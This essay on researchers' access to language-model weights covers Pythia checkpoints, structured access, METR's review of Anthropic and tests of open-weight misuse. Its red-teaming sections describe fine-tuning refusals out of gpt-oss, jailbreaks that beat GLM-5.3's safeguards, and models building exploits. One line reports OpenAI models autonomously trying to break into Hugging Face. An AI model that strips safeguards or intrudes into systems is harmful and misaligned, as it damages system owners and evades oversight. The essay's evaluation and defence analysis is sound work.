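EleutherAI and several partners trained the Pythia models in 2023 because no existing set of models let researchers link each stage of training to the exact text seen up to that point. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf et al., 2023) describes 16 models with 70 million to 12 billion weights, all trained on text in the same order. Each model has 154 public checkpoints, and the project includes a tool that shows exactly which text went into each training step.

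Using this setup, Biderman and colleagues tested whether a model is more likely to memorise a passage that comes late in training, and found that its position makes no difference. They also found that after 65,000 steps, or 45% of the way through training, models with 2.8 billion weights or more began to do better on questions whose key terms were more common in their training text. Smaller models mostly never showed this pattern.

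In an experiment on gender bias that also used the training code, Biderman and colleagues went back to earlier checkpoints and repeated the last 7% or 21% of training with most masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. This reduced the models' bias on a targeted test. Comparing two finished models would have shown the effect of the pronouns less clearly, because the models would usually differ in many other ways.

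Experiments on checkpoints have since complicated the findings on random rewards. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared two checkpoints of Olmo 2. One came from the end of pretraining, after about 3.9 trillion tokens. The other came 5 billion tokens later, at the start of mid-training, a short phase on selected text that includes material for particular tasks. Each checkpoint wrote solutions to arithmetic problems, and a coin toss assigned the rewards. Mao and colleagues then trained both checkpoints on the same solutions and rewards, 16 times for each set of solutions.

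When both checkpoints learned from the earlier one's solutions, the earlier one gained 0.6 points on average and the later one 4.5. When both learned from the later one's solutions, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7 points. Mao and colleagues generated the test problems themselves, so leaked questions cannot fully explain these gains. They think that late in pretraining the model already has the relevant knowledge and skills but cannot readily use them, and that once it enters mid-training, further training can help it use them even when the rewards are random.

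The average gain of 4.5 points comes almost entirely from one run, which went from 13.5% to 80.0%. The other fifteen gained less than half a point on average. This weakens the check that Ettinger and colleagues made on Olmo 3. Gains from random rewards would not have proved contamination, and a few runs with no gain could easily miss an effect this rare. The result does not clear Qwen of contamination, however, because the completion test does not depend on rewards.

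### Why one training run can mislead

Mao and colleagues' sixteen runs started from the same checkpoint, but models trained from scratch with different random seeds also differ by chance. For *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues trained 45 new Pythia models to measure this variation. With the originals, they had ten models at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, and they released about 7,000 new checkpoints.

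The ten models of each size were about equally accurate and learned at similar speeds, but they often gave different answers to the same questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Agreement between models trained with different seeds reached about 0.7 early in training, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there. A researcher with one model could therefore report its accuracy with some confidence, but should not assume that another run of the same recipe would make the same mistakes.

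Two of the 50 models were outliers in accuracy. Both were among the ten largest, with 410 million weights each, and their prediction error jumped during training. Someone who had trained only one of these two would have misjudged the training recipe. Two outliers in ten is a worrying rate, but ten models are too few to show whether larger models are less stable.

Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at models with 410 million weights because they lacked computing power. They mention a suite of ten Llama-style models, each with 7 billion weights and a different random seed, but the suite's developers have not published the checkpoints.

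### Forty-eight models with recipes but no weights

Some researchers publish their code and results but only some of their weights. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu trained 64 models at Meta, each with 1.3 to 8 billion weights, to compare designs. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) tests Canon layers, a small addition that lets each token draw directly on the three tokens before it. The code and results became public in December 2025, and the manuscript appeared in November 2026. Recipes, code and results are available for all 64 models, but weights for only 16.

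Those 16 models are Transformers, the standard design for language models. They form eight pairs, and the two models in each pair differ only in the Canon recipe. In every pair, the model with Canon layers had the higher average score on 13 standard tests. Anyone can download these models and check the scores.

The other 48 are linear models, which replace the Transformer's attention mechanism with a memory that keeps the computation per token constant as a text gets longer. Allen-Zhu reports that linear models can match or beat Transformers on the 13 tests yet cannot reliably find a person's birth year in a passage of 500 tokens. An outsider with the weights could probably check this in an afternoon on a single GPU, but without them would have to train the models again.

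Retraining a model with 8 billion weights costs about $100,000. Twelve of the 48 models are that size (three designs, with and without Canon layers, at two learning rates), so retraining them would cost about $1.2 million. A well-funded group could use the published code to test whether the designs behave as Allen-Zhu reports, which is a stronger check than rerunning the existing weights. But few groups will pay that much just to confirm the result of a cheap test.

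Cost also affected the original experiments. Allen-Zhu trained every configuration at its two or three best learning rates rather than repeating runs with different seeds. This shows whether a result holds in a second run and whether the learning rate was well chosen, but it does not measure variation by chance alone. For the Transformers, the worst model with Canon layers beat the best one without them in all four combinations of size and training length, so luck is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

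### What each released material makes possible

The weights are the most useful single item, because every experiment on a finished model needs them. Researchers can use each of the other materials to answer questions that they can't answer from the weights.

| Material | What outsiders can do with it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Repeat a measurement, test for memorised questions and study the model's internal activity | The completion test on Qwen |
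| Training data | Look up what the model has read | The search for drug names in Olmo 3's training text |
| Training code | Train again with one thing changed | The pronoun experiment on Pythia |
| Checkpoints | Find out when a behaviour appears | The random-reward experiments on Olmo 2 |
| Runs with different seeds | Separate the effect of a recipe from luck | The ten versions of each small Pythia model |

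These materials are more useful together. The pronoun experiment needed checkpoints, data and code, and the code for Allen-Zhu's linear models is of little use to a group that cannot afford to train them.

A developer already has the data, the code and at least some checkpoints when training ends, though publishing them takes work. Extra random seeds, however, require new training runs, which is why the studies that have them mostly use small models.

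## Access for researchers without publishing the weights

Researchers needed the weights of Qwen, Olmo and Pythia for their experiments, but they did not need the files on their own computers. A developer can run a model for outside researchers, or lend it to a host under contract, without publishing the weights. Such arrangements are called structured access. If they serve science as well as publication does, science does not need the weights to be published.

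### What each arrangement could solve

Researchers have three problems with closed models: providers change or withdraw versions, surround the model with hidden software, and return only text. The table shows how far six arrangements would solve these problems if their operators ran them well.

| Arrangement | Does the version stay available? | Can researchers test the bare model? | Do they get more than text? |
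|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed versions kept running for years | Yes | Only if the provider offers it | No |
| Full output probabilities through an API | No | Only if the provider offers it | Probabilities, but not internal activity |
| Research programme run by the developer | While the programme lasts | If the developer allows it | If the developer allows it |
| Hosting service that exposes internal activity | While the service runs | Yes | Yes |
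| Weights held by a trusted third party | Yes | Yes | Yes, within the contract |
| Weights published at retirement | Yes, from then on | Yes, from then on | Yes, from then on |

### Fixed versions, probabilities and research programmes

The simplest arrangement is for a provider to keep each dated version of a model running for, say, ten years. Researchers could then repeat an old experiment through the API for about what it cost the first time. Michaelov and colleagues add that users need some assurance that a version has not changed. A developer could publish a fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if any weight does. But users who see only the answers cannot tell whether the company is running those weights, so someone independent would have to inspect the servers.

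The main obstacle is cost. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) explains that the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to the number of models the company serves. An old model takes up GPU memory even when hardly anyone uses it.

Anthropic has made one exception, for Claude Opus 3. It retired the model on 5 January 2026, almost two years after its release, but paying subscribers can still use it in the Claude app and anyone can apply for API access, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The company intends to grant these requests liberally. It chose Opus 3 because many users and researchers found its character unusually interesting, and it makes no promise to do the same for other models. The exception does not make it easier to check the 172 biomedical papers that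 used Claude Sonnet 3.5, which Anthropic retired about two months before Opus 3.

For a grammar test, an API has to accept the researcher's own text and return a probability for every token in it. Some APIs already return probabilities for the tokens that the model wrote, which help in judging the model's confidence in its own answer but are not enough for a grammar test. Michaelov and colleagues also point out that the providers do not explain how they calculate these probabilities.

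Giving researchers the probability of every possible next token would be technically easy, because the program calculates these probabilities anyway. Competition is a likelier reason for withholding them, since a rival can learn more from the full probabilities than from a model's text, which makes distillation easier. A provider could reduce that danger by sharing the probabilities only with approved researchers.

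Some developers run their own programmes for approved researchers, but the depth of access has varied a lot. Meta offered approved researchers the weights of its largest OPT model, which would solve all three problems for those it admitted. OpenAI let approved researchers keep using Codex after withdrawing it, but only through the API and apparently for about nine months. If a paper mentions only "researcher access", readers therefore learn little about whether they could check its results.

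### Studying a model on somebody else's computers

The US National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which the National Science Foundation supports, and the European Deep Inference Fabric (eDIF) already give researchers free access to the internal activity of widely used open-weight models, as Michaelov and colleagues report. Each of these public services keeps a model loaded on its own GPUs. A researcher writes a short program, for instance with the NNsight tool, that records the activity at a chosen layer, or changes it and lets the model continue. The service runs the program and sends back the results.

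Anyone can download these models, so the benefit is not having to supply the hardware to run them. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes releasing a model from making it accessible, and illustrates the difference with prices from early 2025. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights. Running it at two bytes per weight, with the longest text it accepts, took 12 H100 GPUs, which cost about $300,000 without the servers to put them in. Adjusting all of its weights with further training took 3.25 terabytes of memory, or 41 H100s, which would cost about $1 million. Few laboratories would buy that for one experiment. They could rent the GPUs instead, but a service like NDIF lets many users share a single copy of the model.

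NDIF and eDIF do not provide access to any closed model. Their users also do not depend on them as they would on a closed model's provider, because if either service stops hosting a model, users can download the weights and run them elsewhere.

A developer could offer the same kind of service for a closed model, giving researchers recordings of its activity but not the file of weights. It would have to cap the recordings each user receives, or check each experiment before running it, because enough exact recordings would reveal the weights. Much of a language model consists of steps that multiply a list of numbers by a grid of weights. Anyone who recorded the exact numbers going into and coming out of such a step, for enough different inputs, could solve for the weights. If the list has 4,096 numbers, about 4,096 suitably different recordings would be enough in principle. NDIF's hosts don't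 have this problem, since the weights are already public.

### Weights in the hands of a third party

A developer could also hand the weights to an independent custodian, much as Eric Zelikman suggested for GPT-2 in 2019. The custodian, perhaps a national computing centre, would store the weights, run the model without the company's hidden software and carry out experiments for outside researchers. The developer could no longer end access early, and the custodian could check the file against a published fingerprint.

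The original GPT-3 models stayed available from Microsoft for months after OpenAI shut them down, which shows why a second host matters. But Microsoft was selling access and chose when to end it, whereas a custodian would have to commit to an end date in advance.

Giving an outside custodian a copy of the weights gives thieves another copy to steal, and nobody can take back a stolen file. The custodian would also need enough GPUs to run frontier models and enough staff to judge the experiments. Most importantly, the developer would have to agree, and so far companies have preferred to bring in outsiders rather than share the weights.

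### Promises to preserve retired models

If a developer deletes a model's weights, researchers can no longer get access to the model. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve, for at least as long as the company exists, the weights of every model it had released and of every model it put to significant internal use from then on. Its reasons included the loss to research on past models and, more speculatively, the possibility that models have interests of their own. It described the promise as a small, low-cost first step. The cost does seem low, since even the 5.6 terabytes of Kimi K3.1 Pro would fit on one large hard drive.

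In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Zvi Mowshowitz praised Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights as going beyond anything seen at other AI companies, but he wanted practical ways to keep some access to old models. If outside researchers have no access to a preserved model, they can't study it any more than if it had been deleted. Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company's list of current and retired models, acknowledges that researchers lose access to retired models for "ongoing and comparative studies". It also says Anthropic hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. That could be through the API, and Anthropic has not committed to publishing any weights.

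Publishing the weights at retirement would spare the developer the cost of running old models, which Anthropic cites as a reason for withdrawing them, because whoever wanted to use an old model would pay to run it. If the developer also kept each version unchanged while it was available, researchers could repeat an experiment through the API until the retirement date and on downloaded weights afterwards. Results obtained through an app would still be hard to repeat exactly unless the developer also published the system prompt and filters.

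However, a retired model can still be useful to a competitor or a criminal. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 3.5 only 16 months after releasing it. A developer could wait a few more years before publishing its weights, as OpenAI waited nine months with GPT-2, but research on that model would stop in the meantime.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic invited METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier models, to check how fast Anthropic's own research was speeding up. Published weights would not have revealed this. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October. METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its assessments, though AI companies have given it free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

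It was hard for outsiders to tell whether AI progress was accelerating because some of the evidence came from unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz points out that someone who looks only at public models can argue that progress jumped once and otherwise continued at its old rate. The acceleration is clear only when the data include internal models.

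According to METR's summary, which Mowshowitz reproduces, METR had access to the scores of unreleased models on internal tests, records of how efficiently Anthropic trains its models, figures for computing and spending on AI agents, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. The interviews left out particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic refused to supply information. Two Anthropic researchers met METR's team often, collected data for it and did some of the analysis. METR probably could not have done the work in eleven weeks without them, but their help also means that the company under examination prepared part of the evidence.

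METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. With less certainty, it attributed most of the speedup to Anthropic's use of AI in research. Its view of what might slow progress changed several times as it received more detailed information, so a team with less detailed access might well have published a different conclusion.

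Private access also let METR compare what Anthropic had told the public with what it had written internally. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a risk report from August. Anthropic wrote publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while its private central estimate was just under two and it thought a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

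The public cannot check most of this. Under the agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's text, while METR could disclose any removals and whether its findings depended on the missing parts. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But for the parts Anthropic removed, readers cannot even recalculate a result from saved numbers, which is the least demanding kind of check.

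Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, worsening the risks that worried METR, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check.

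That defence explains why Anthropic would not publish the evidence, but not why it would refuse to show it to a second checker in confidence. Liam Byrne, who chairs a committee of British MPs, asked Anthropic for the full report on 27 November. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), giving the same reasons as McCandlish. Byrne (2026) replied that day, under the same title, that commercial sensitivity does not rule out confidential disclosure to Parliament, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

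### Who chooses the checkers

Anthropic announced a deeper arrangement with METR three weeks before the assessment came out. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people or competitors, so it gives evaluators deep access and lets them publish their reasoning.

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may criticise in public. Other evaluators get less favourable terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity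 non-profit reviewing the biological and chemical weapons chapter of the August report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

The case for this kind of access is strongest where misuse is the worry. The developer knows who is using the model and can cut off anyone who abuses it, which is impossible once people have downloaded the weights. The British committee also heard that nobody can reliably recall a model once it has been widely copied, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

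The drawback of this kind of access is that the company chooses who evaluates it. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, although Anthropic became more open as negotiations went on. Anthropic says evaluators should own no shares in the company they assess, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but an evaluator still needs the company's goodwill to be invited back.

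Under structured access, science could lose research like Wu and colleagues' study of Qwen's memorised test questions. They needed nobody's permission to test whether the model had seen the questions in advance. With structured access, they would have had to ask its developer, Alibaba, to approve an experiment likely to embarrass the company. Alibaba might have agreed, but a researcher who expects a refusal may never apply, and no one would know which experiments had not been done.

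With a legal right of access, developers could no longer decide whether to let researchers study their models. The British committee found that evaluators have no guaranteed access to models, and it wants a regulator that can demand independent verification of safety claims. But this power would mainly serve safety checks, and a psychologist or linguist who wants to repeat a published experiment would probably not qualify. Scientists publish tens of thousands of papers a year that use language models, and no company will give in-house access to everyone who wants to check them. Most of these researchers would gain more from old versions that stay available, or from weights published when a model is retired, than from the kind of access that METR has.

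## Tests of how released weights can be misused

The main objection to releasing weights is that publishing them for scientists also makes them available to anyone who wants to use them for fraud, hacking or worse.

A company that publishes a model's weights can no longer watch for misuse or block dangerous requests, and people who download the weights can train away the model's built-in safeguards. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models, stresses that this loss of control is permanent. According to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, people can copy and redistribute the weights and run them on private machines that nobody monitors. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability after publishing the weights can do little except warn people.

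People misuse closed models too. Anthropic (2026) reported in September that over six months it had found and disrupted a series of cyber operations in which attackers, including suspected state-sponsored groups and criminals seeking money, used Claude. Anthropic could do this because the attackers were using its servers. Nobody can compile a similar record for a downloaded model, so the evidence about released weights comes mostly from tests in which researchers play the attacker.

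### Marginal risk

Developers usually base release decisions on marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools and models. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, call it differential harm. Their team at OpenAI gave it more importance than the company had in earlier releases, because a developer can do little about misuse once the weights are public.

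Marginal risk is the right measure because a developer who withholds a model can prevent only the harm it would add to what existing tools already allow. Many downloadable models can already write a convincing scam email, so withholding one more would protect nobody, and researchers would lose the use of it. But if a new model could guide a beginner through making a dangerous pathogen and no existing tool could, releasing it would add a great deal of risk, even if it were mediocre at everything else.

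Estimating marginal risk takes several steps:

1. Specify the harm and who would cause it, for example a small criminal group breaking into company networks.
2. Find out what that group can already do with ordinary software, other downloadable models and whatever closed models let through.
3. Find out what it could do with the new model, including after modifying it.
4. Compare the two, and allow for what defenders can do with the same model or with time to prepare.

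Researchers usually treat higher scores on tests as a sign that a model is more dangerous, and rarely measure what attackers can do with it. Wallace and colleagues list several problems with relying on test scores. Models rank differently on different tests, and most of the tests are harmless exercises that stand in for one step of an attack. Some scores are uncertain by several points, which can be more than the difference between two models. The scores also leave out things that matter to an attacker, such as how easy a model is to adapt.

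The second step raises the harder question of how much help attackers can already get from closed models. If they can easily get around the safeguards on a strong closed model, a weaker open one adds little. If the safeguards hold, the open model may be the strongest one attackers can use, even if it is months behind the closed one.

Judging each release only against the last can also hide growing risk, because nobody can recall published weights and every release permanently raises the baseline for the next. Ten developers could each publish a model slightly more dangerous than the one before and truthfully call the marginal risk small, even if the tenth model was far more dangerous than the first. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend that developers also consider absolute risk, meaning how much harm people could do with the model regardless of what else is available.

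### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI asked whether attackers could train the larger model to what it calls High capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking. In biology, High means that a model gives beginners meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

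Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often the released version refused dangerous requests. Wallace and colleagues considered this the wrong test, because a determined attacker would modify the model, so they attacked their own model. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could train an existing model further but could not build one like gpt-oss from scratch. This is a sensible choice for estimating marginal risk, since such an attacker mainly gains the expensive pretraining from a release.

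The team made a version of gpt-oss that no longer refused requests. They trained it further on biology with access to a web browser, trained another version on hacking exercises, and kept both private. The table compares the biology version with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below High, and with open-weight models available at the time.

| Biology test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
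|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that experts rarely write down | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding mistakes in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Written answers about creating a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference |
| Working out why an experiment went wrong | Worse | Clearly better |
| Four tests by SecureBio, on average | About the same | 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1 |

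Even after the extra training, gpt-oss did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in protocols. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing the model might slightly increase biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier.

The comparison with o3 is less useful. The team used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to estimate the most an attacker might get out of a closed model. The public could not use that version, so an attacker who failed to get around o3's safeguards would gain more from gpt-oss than this comparison suggests.

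The comparison with other open models is fairer, and gpt-oss did somewhat better than they did. Its lead was clearest on working out why experiments fail. For that test, biologists with doctorates wrote down 52 protocols they had used themselves that cannot be found online, so contamination probably doesn't explain the lead. But Wallace and colleagues gave the extra training only to their own model and tested the others as released. An attacker could have trained those further too, so the true lead was probably smaller.

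Hacking was less of a worry in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on 264 challenges from hacking competitions and tested it on harder, professional-level ones. Its score rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. They estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker might manage that many attempts on a private copy of the software, but would probably not risk them on a monitored live system.

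The team also tested the models in five simulated computer networks, and every model, including o3, scored 0% unless it received hints. Most failures came from misjudging time limits, having trouble with tools and abandoning promising approaches too soon, and had little to do with hacking.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either field. OpenAI set the threshold and judged its own model against it, although it brought in SecureBio and published a long list of weaknesses. The training sets were small and the tools simple, so a well-funded attacker might have got further. Wallace and colleagues warned that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach High.

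### How far open models trail closed ones

Models' hacking ability improved quickly over the following year. In July 2026 AISI published its first public estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking. It tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June, and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

AISI gave each model 70 tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher, with five attempts at each. The easiest suit someone with a technical background and little security experience, and the hardest usually need an expert with at least ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

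AISI also ran the models in a simulated company network of about 20 computers, called The Last Ones. A complete attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models at hacking.

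AISI's headline estimate, a lag of four to seven months, therefore describes the best open-weight model, and others may be further behind. In 2025 AISI measured a lag of six to ten months. The newer estimate probably overstates the lag slightly, since AISI did not try hard to get the best out of the open models. It is also less reliable for long attacks than for short tasks, because AISI has fewer simulated networks than short tasks, and the networks have no defenders.

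The open models were also cheaper to use. One full-length run in the simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, compared with an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices.

Other evidence is consistent with AISI's estimate. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2 and found its hacking skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6. For abilities in general, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimates the lag at four to eight months, using data from outside the institute.

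When closed models are improving fast, open-weight models that trail them by a few months can still be far less capable. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest advances in hacking that AISI had seen. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model, in July, and AISI and CAISI tested it together on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. Models are scored on how far they get towards an exploit, a working attack that uses a flaw.

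The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports average scores of 32.2% for Kimi K3, 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and 76.2% for the leading American models. The American models gained full control of the target on 20 of 41 flaws, and the two Chinese models on none. In The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average and the American models 28.5, but Kimi K3 finished the attack in one run out of ten.

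AISI treats the lag as time to prepare. Defenders who can use the strongest closed models have a few months to find and fix flaws before attackers can download similar ones.

### GLM-5.3

Some observers found Kimi K3's results reassuring. A week after its release, a commentator in Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* wrote that Chinese open models did not yet seem capable of doing much damage. In August, Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai reported that the model scored higher on one test of that skill than Anthropic's Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model.

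Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic published their own analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, on 29 September. They concluded that GLM-5.3, like Claude Mythos Preview, could build complete exploits without human help. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to vetted defenders, but anyone can download GLM-5.3. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

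The main figures are in Kumari (2026), *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could be due to chance. On Anthropic's own harder test, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4 of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had done so in none.

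Fasano and colleagues also measured how much human work an attack still needs. With less than an hour of guidance from a researcher, GLM-5.3 found unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into a working exploit over a day. The team reported the flaws to the browser's maintainers. In another test, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two publicly known flaws into an exploit. That took 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of model time, and cost $20.40. A rule that allowed developers to publish only their smaller models would not have kept this ability private.

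Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it benefits if customers see a cheap rival as dangerous and Claude as safe. OpenAI has the same interest, and its president, Greg Brockman, warned in August about open models with strong hacking skills, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. But organisations that sell no rival model have confirmed much of what Anthropic found. Kumari reports that CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date and put it about four months behind the American frontier. CAISI belongs to a government that sees China as a competitor, but its estimate fits Anthropic's result, since GLM-5.3 came out in August, four months after Mythos Preview.

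The security firm Irregular also tested GLM-5.3, which completed three of 13 simulated attacks and refused none of the tasks. This was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, but far behind the strongest closed one. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

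GLM-5.3's score on finding old flaws in open-source programs could exaggerate its ability to find new ones. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. The model may therefore have remembered some of these flaws rather than discovered them, though it did find some new flaws in Anthropic's browser test.

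The release of GLM-5.3 was probably a real advance for attackers without special access. In July, the best open-weight models had built no complete exploits on ExploitBench. In September, GLM-5.3 built one in about an eighth of its attempts. Different teams ran the two tests, and their set-ups may have differed, but that is unlikely to explain the whole change. The closed models that could do as much were either restricted to vetted users or had safeguards that held in Anthropic's tests.

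All the tests took place in simulations or isolated environments, and they do not measure whether attackers have done more damage since August. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 two months before GLM-5.3, and Kimi K3 came out between the two. A developer comparing its model only with the last open release could have called every step small except the last.

### How many developers run such tests

Few developers of open-weight models test them as thoroughly as OpenAI tested gpt-oss. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, published by the American research institute RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that existing tests suit closed models and miss the particular risks of open weights. They proposed four criteria for testing open-weight models and reviewed 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four criteria,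 and most met none.

This finding is about testing and does not show that the models were dangerous. Most of the 37 families may be too weak to add any risk. Paskov and colleagues also published their criteria after these models came out, so the developers could not have been aiming to meet them. But the gap in testing includes capable models. CAISI noted that Z.ai reported no hacking scores for GLM-5.2, which was probably the strongest open-weight model at hacking when it came out. Z.ai did better with GLM-5.3, publishing scores and delaying the release of the weights, but two weeks of testing did not produce safeguards that held.

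The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes how the safety non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on hacking and biology. The model was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and refused none of the tasks. Such results would have been more useful before the release, when the developer could still act on them.

### Removing dangerous material from the training data

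One partial remedy is to filter the most dangerous material out of the training data. This suits open weights better than most safeguards do, because the model lacks that knowledge wherever it runs and an attacker has to put it back. A filter on a company's server, by contrast, has no effect on a model running elsewhere.

OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material out of the training text for gpt-oss, and separately cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model that is about as good on general tests but was trained on the full biology datasets. After they trained both models not to refuse requests, o4-mini did no better at biology, contrary to their expectation, so the halving apparently had little effect.

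Wallace and colleagues found this somewhat reassuring, because if a model loses almost nothing when its biology data is halved, an attacker may gain little by training it on more biology text. However, they did not train the model on the documents OpenAI had removed as hazardous, and they list this as one way a real attacker might do better than they did. They also cite more hopeful 2025 work by O'Brien and others, which concluded that filtering can build tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models.

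Filtering the training data works less well when the model can search the web, because it can look up some of what it never learned. Browsing was one of the main reasons gpt-oss improved at biology. Filtering also works poorly against hacking, because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skills as writing or repairing programs. A developer that removed everything useful for hacking would produce a model that is bad at programming. Most of gpt-oss's failures in the hacking tests were general ones, such as stopping too early, and developers are trying hard to fix those for ordinary users.

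Other techniques modify the finished model by erasing particular knowledge or making the weights harder to retrain. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, researchers have criticised these techniques for weakening useful abilities or being too easy to get around.

Filtering a model's training text harms science less than withholding the model. If a developer removes too much, biologists get a worse tool, but researchers can check published results just as easily as with an unfiltered model, because everyone uses the same weights. A developer of a fully open model can also publish the filtered text.

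### Defenders and safety researchers

Open models also help people who protect systems. A program that finds flaws is as useful to a company that wants to fix them as to a criminal who wants to exploit them, and Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that defenders can benefit from GLM-5.3. But their best evidence of this comes from a closed model, Claude Mythos Preview, which vetted organisations used to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. That is good evidence that strong models help defenders, but it does not show that defenders need the weights.

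A better example for open weights is from July, when OpenAI models tried on their own to break into Hugging Face. Hugging Face fought them off partly with open-weight models, according to The Decoder. A defender that runs its own model does not have to send sensitive records to an outside provider, or depend on one that might refuse the work or withdraw the model partway through.

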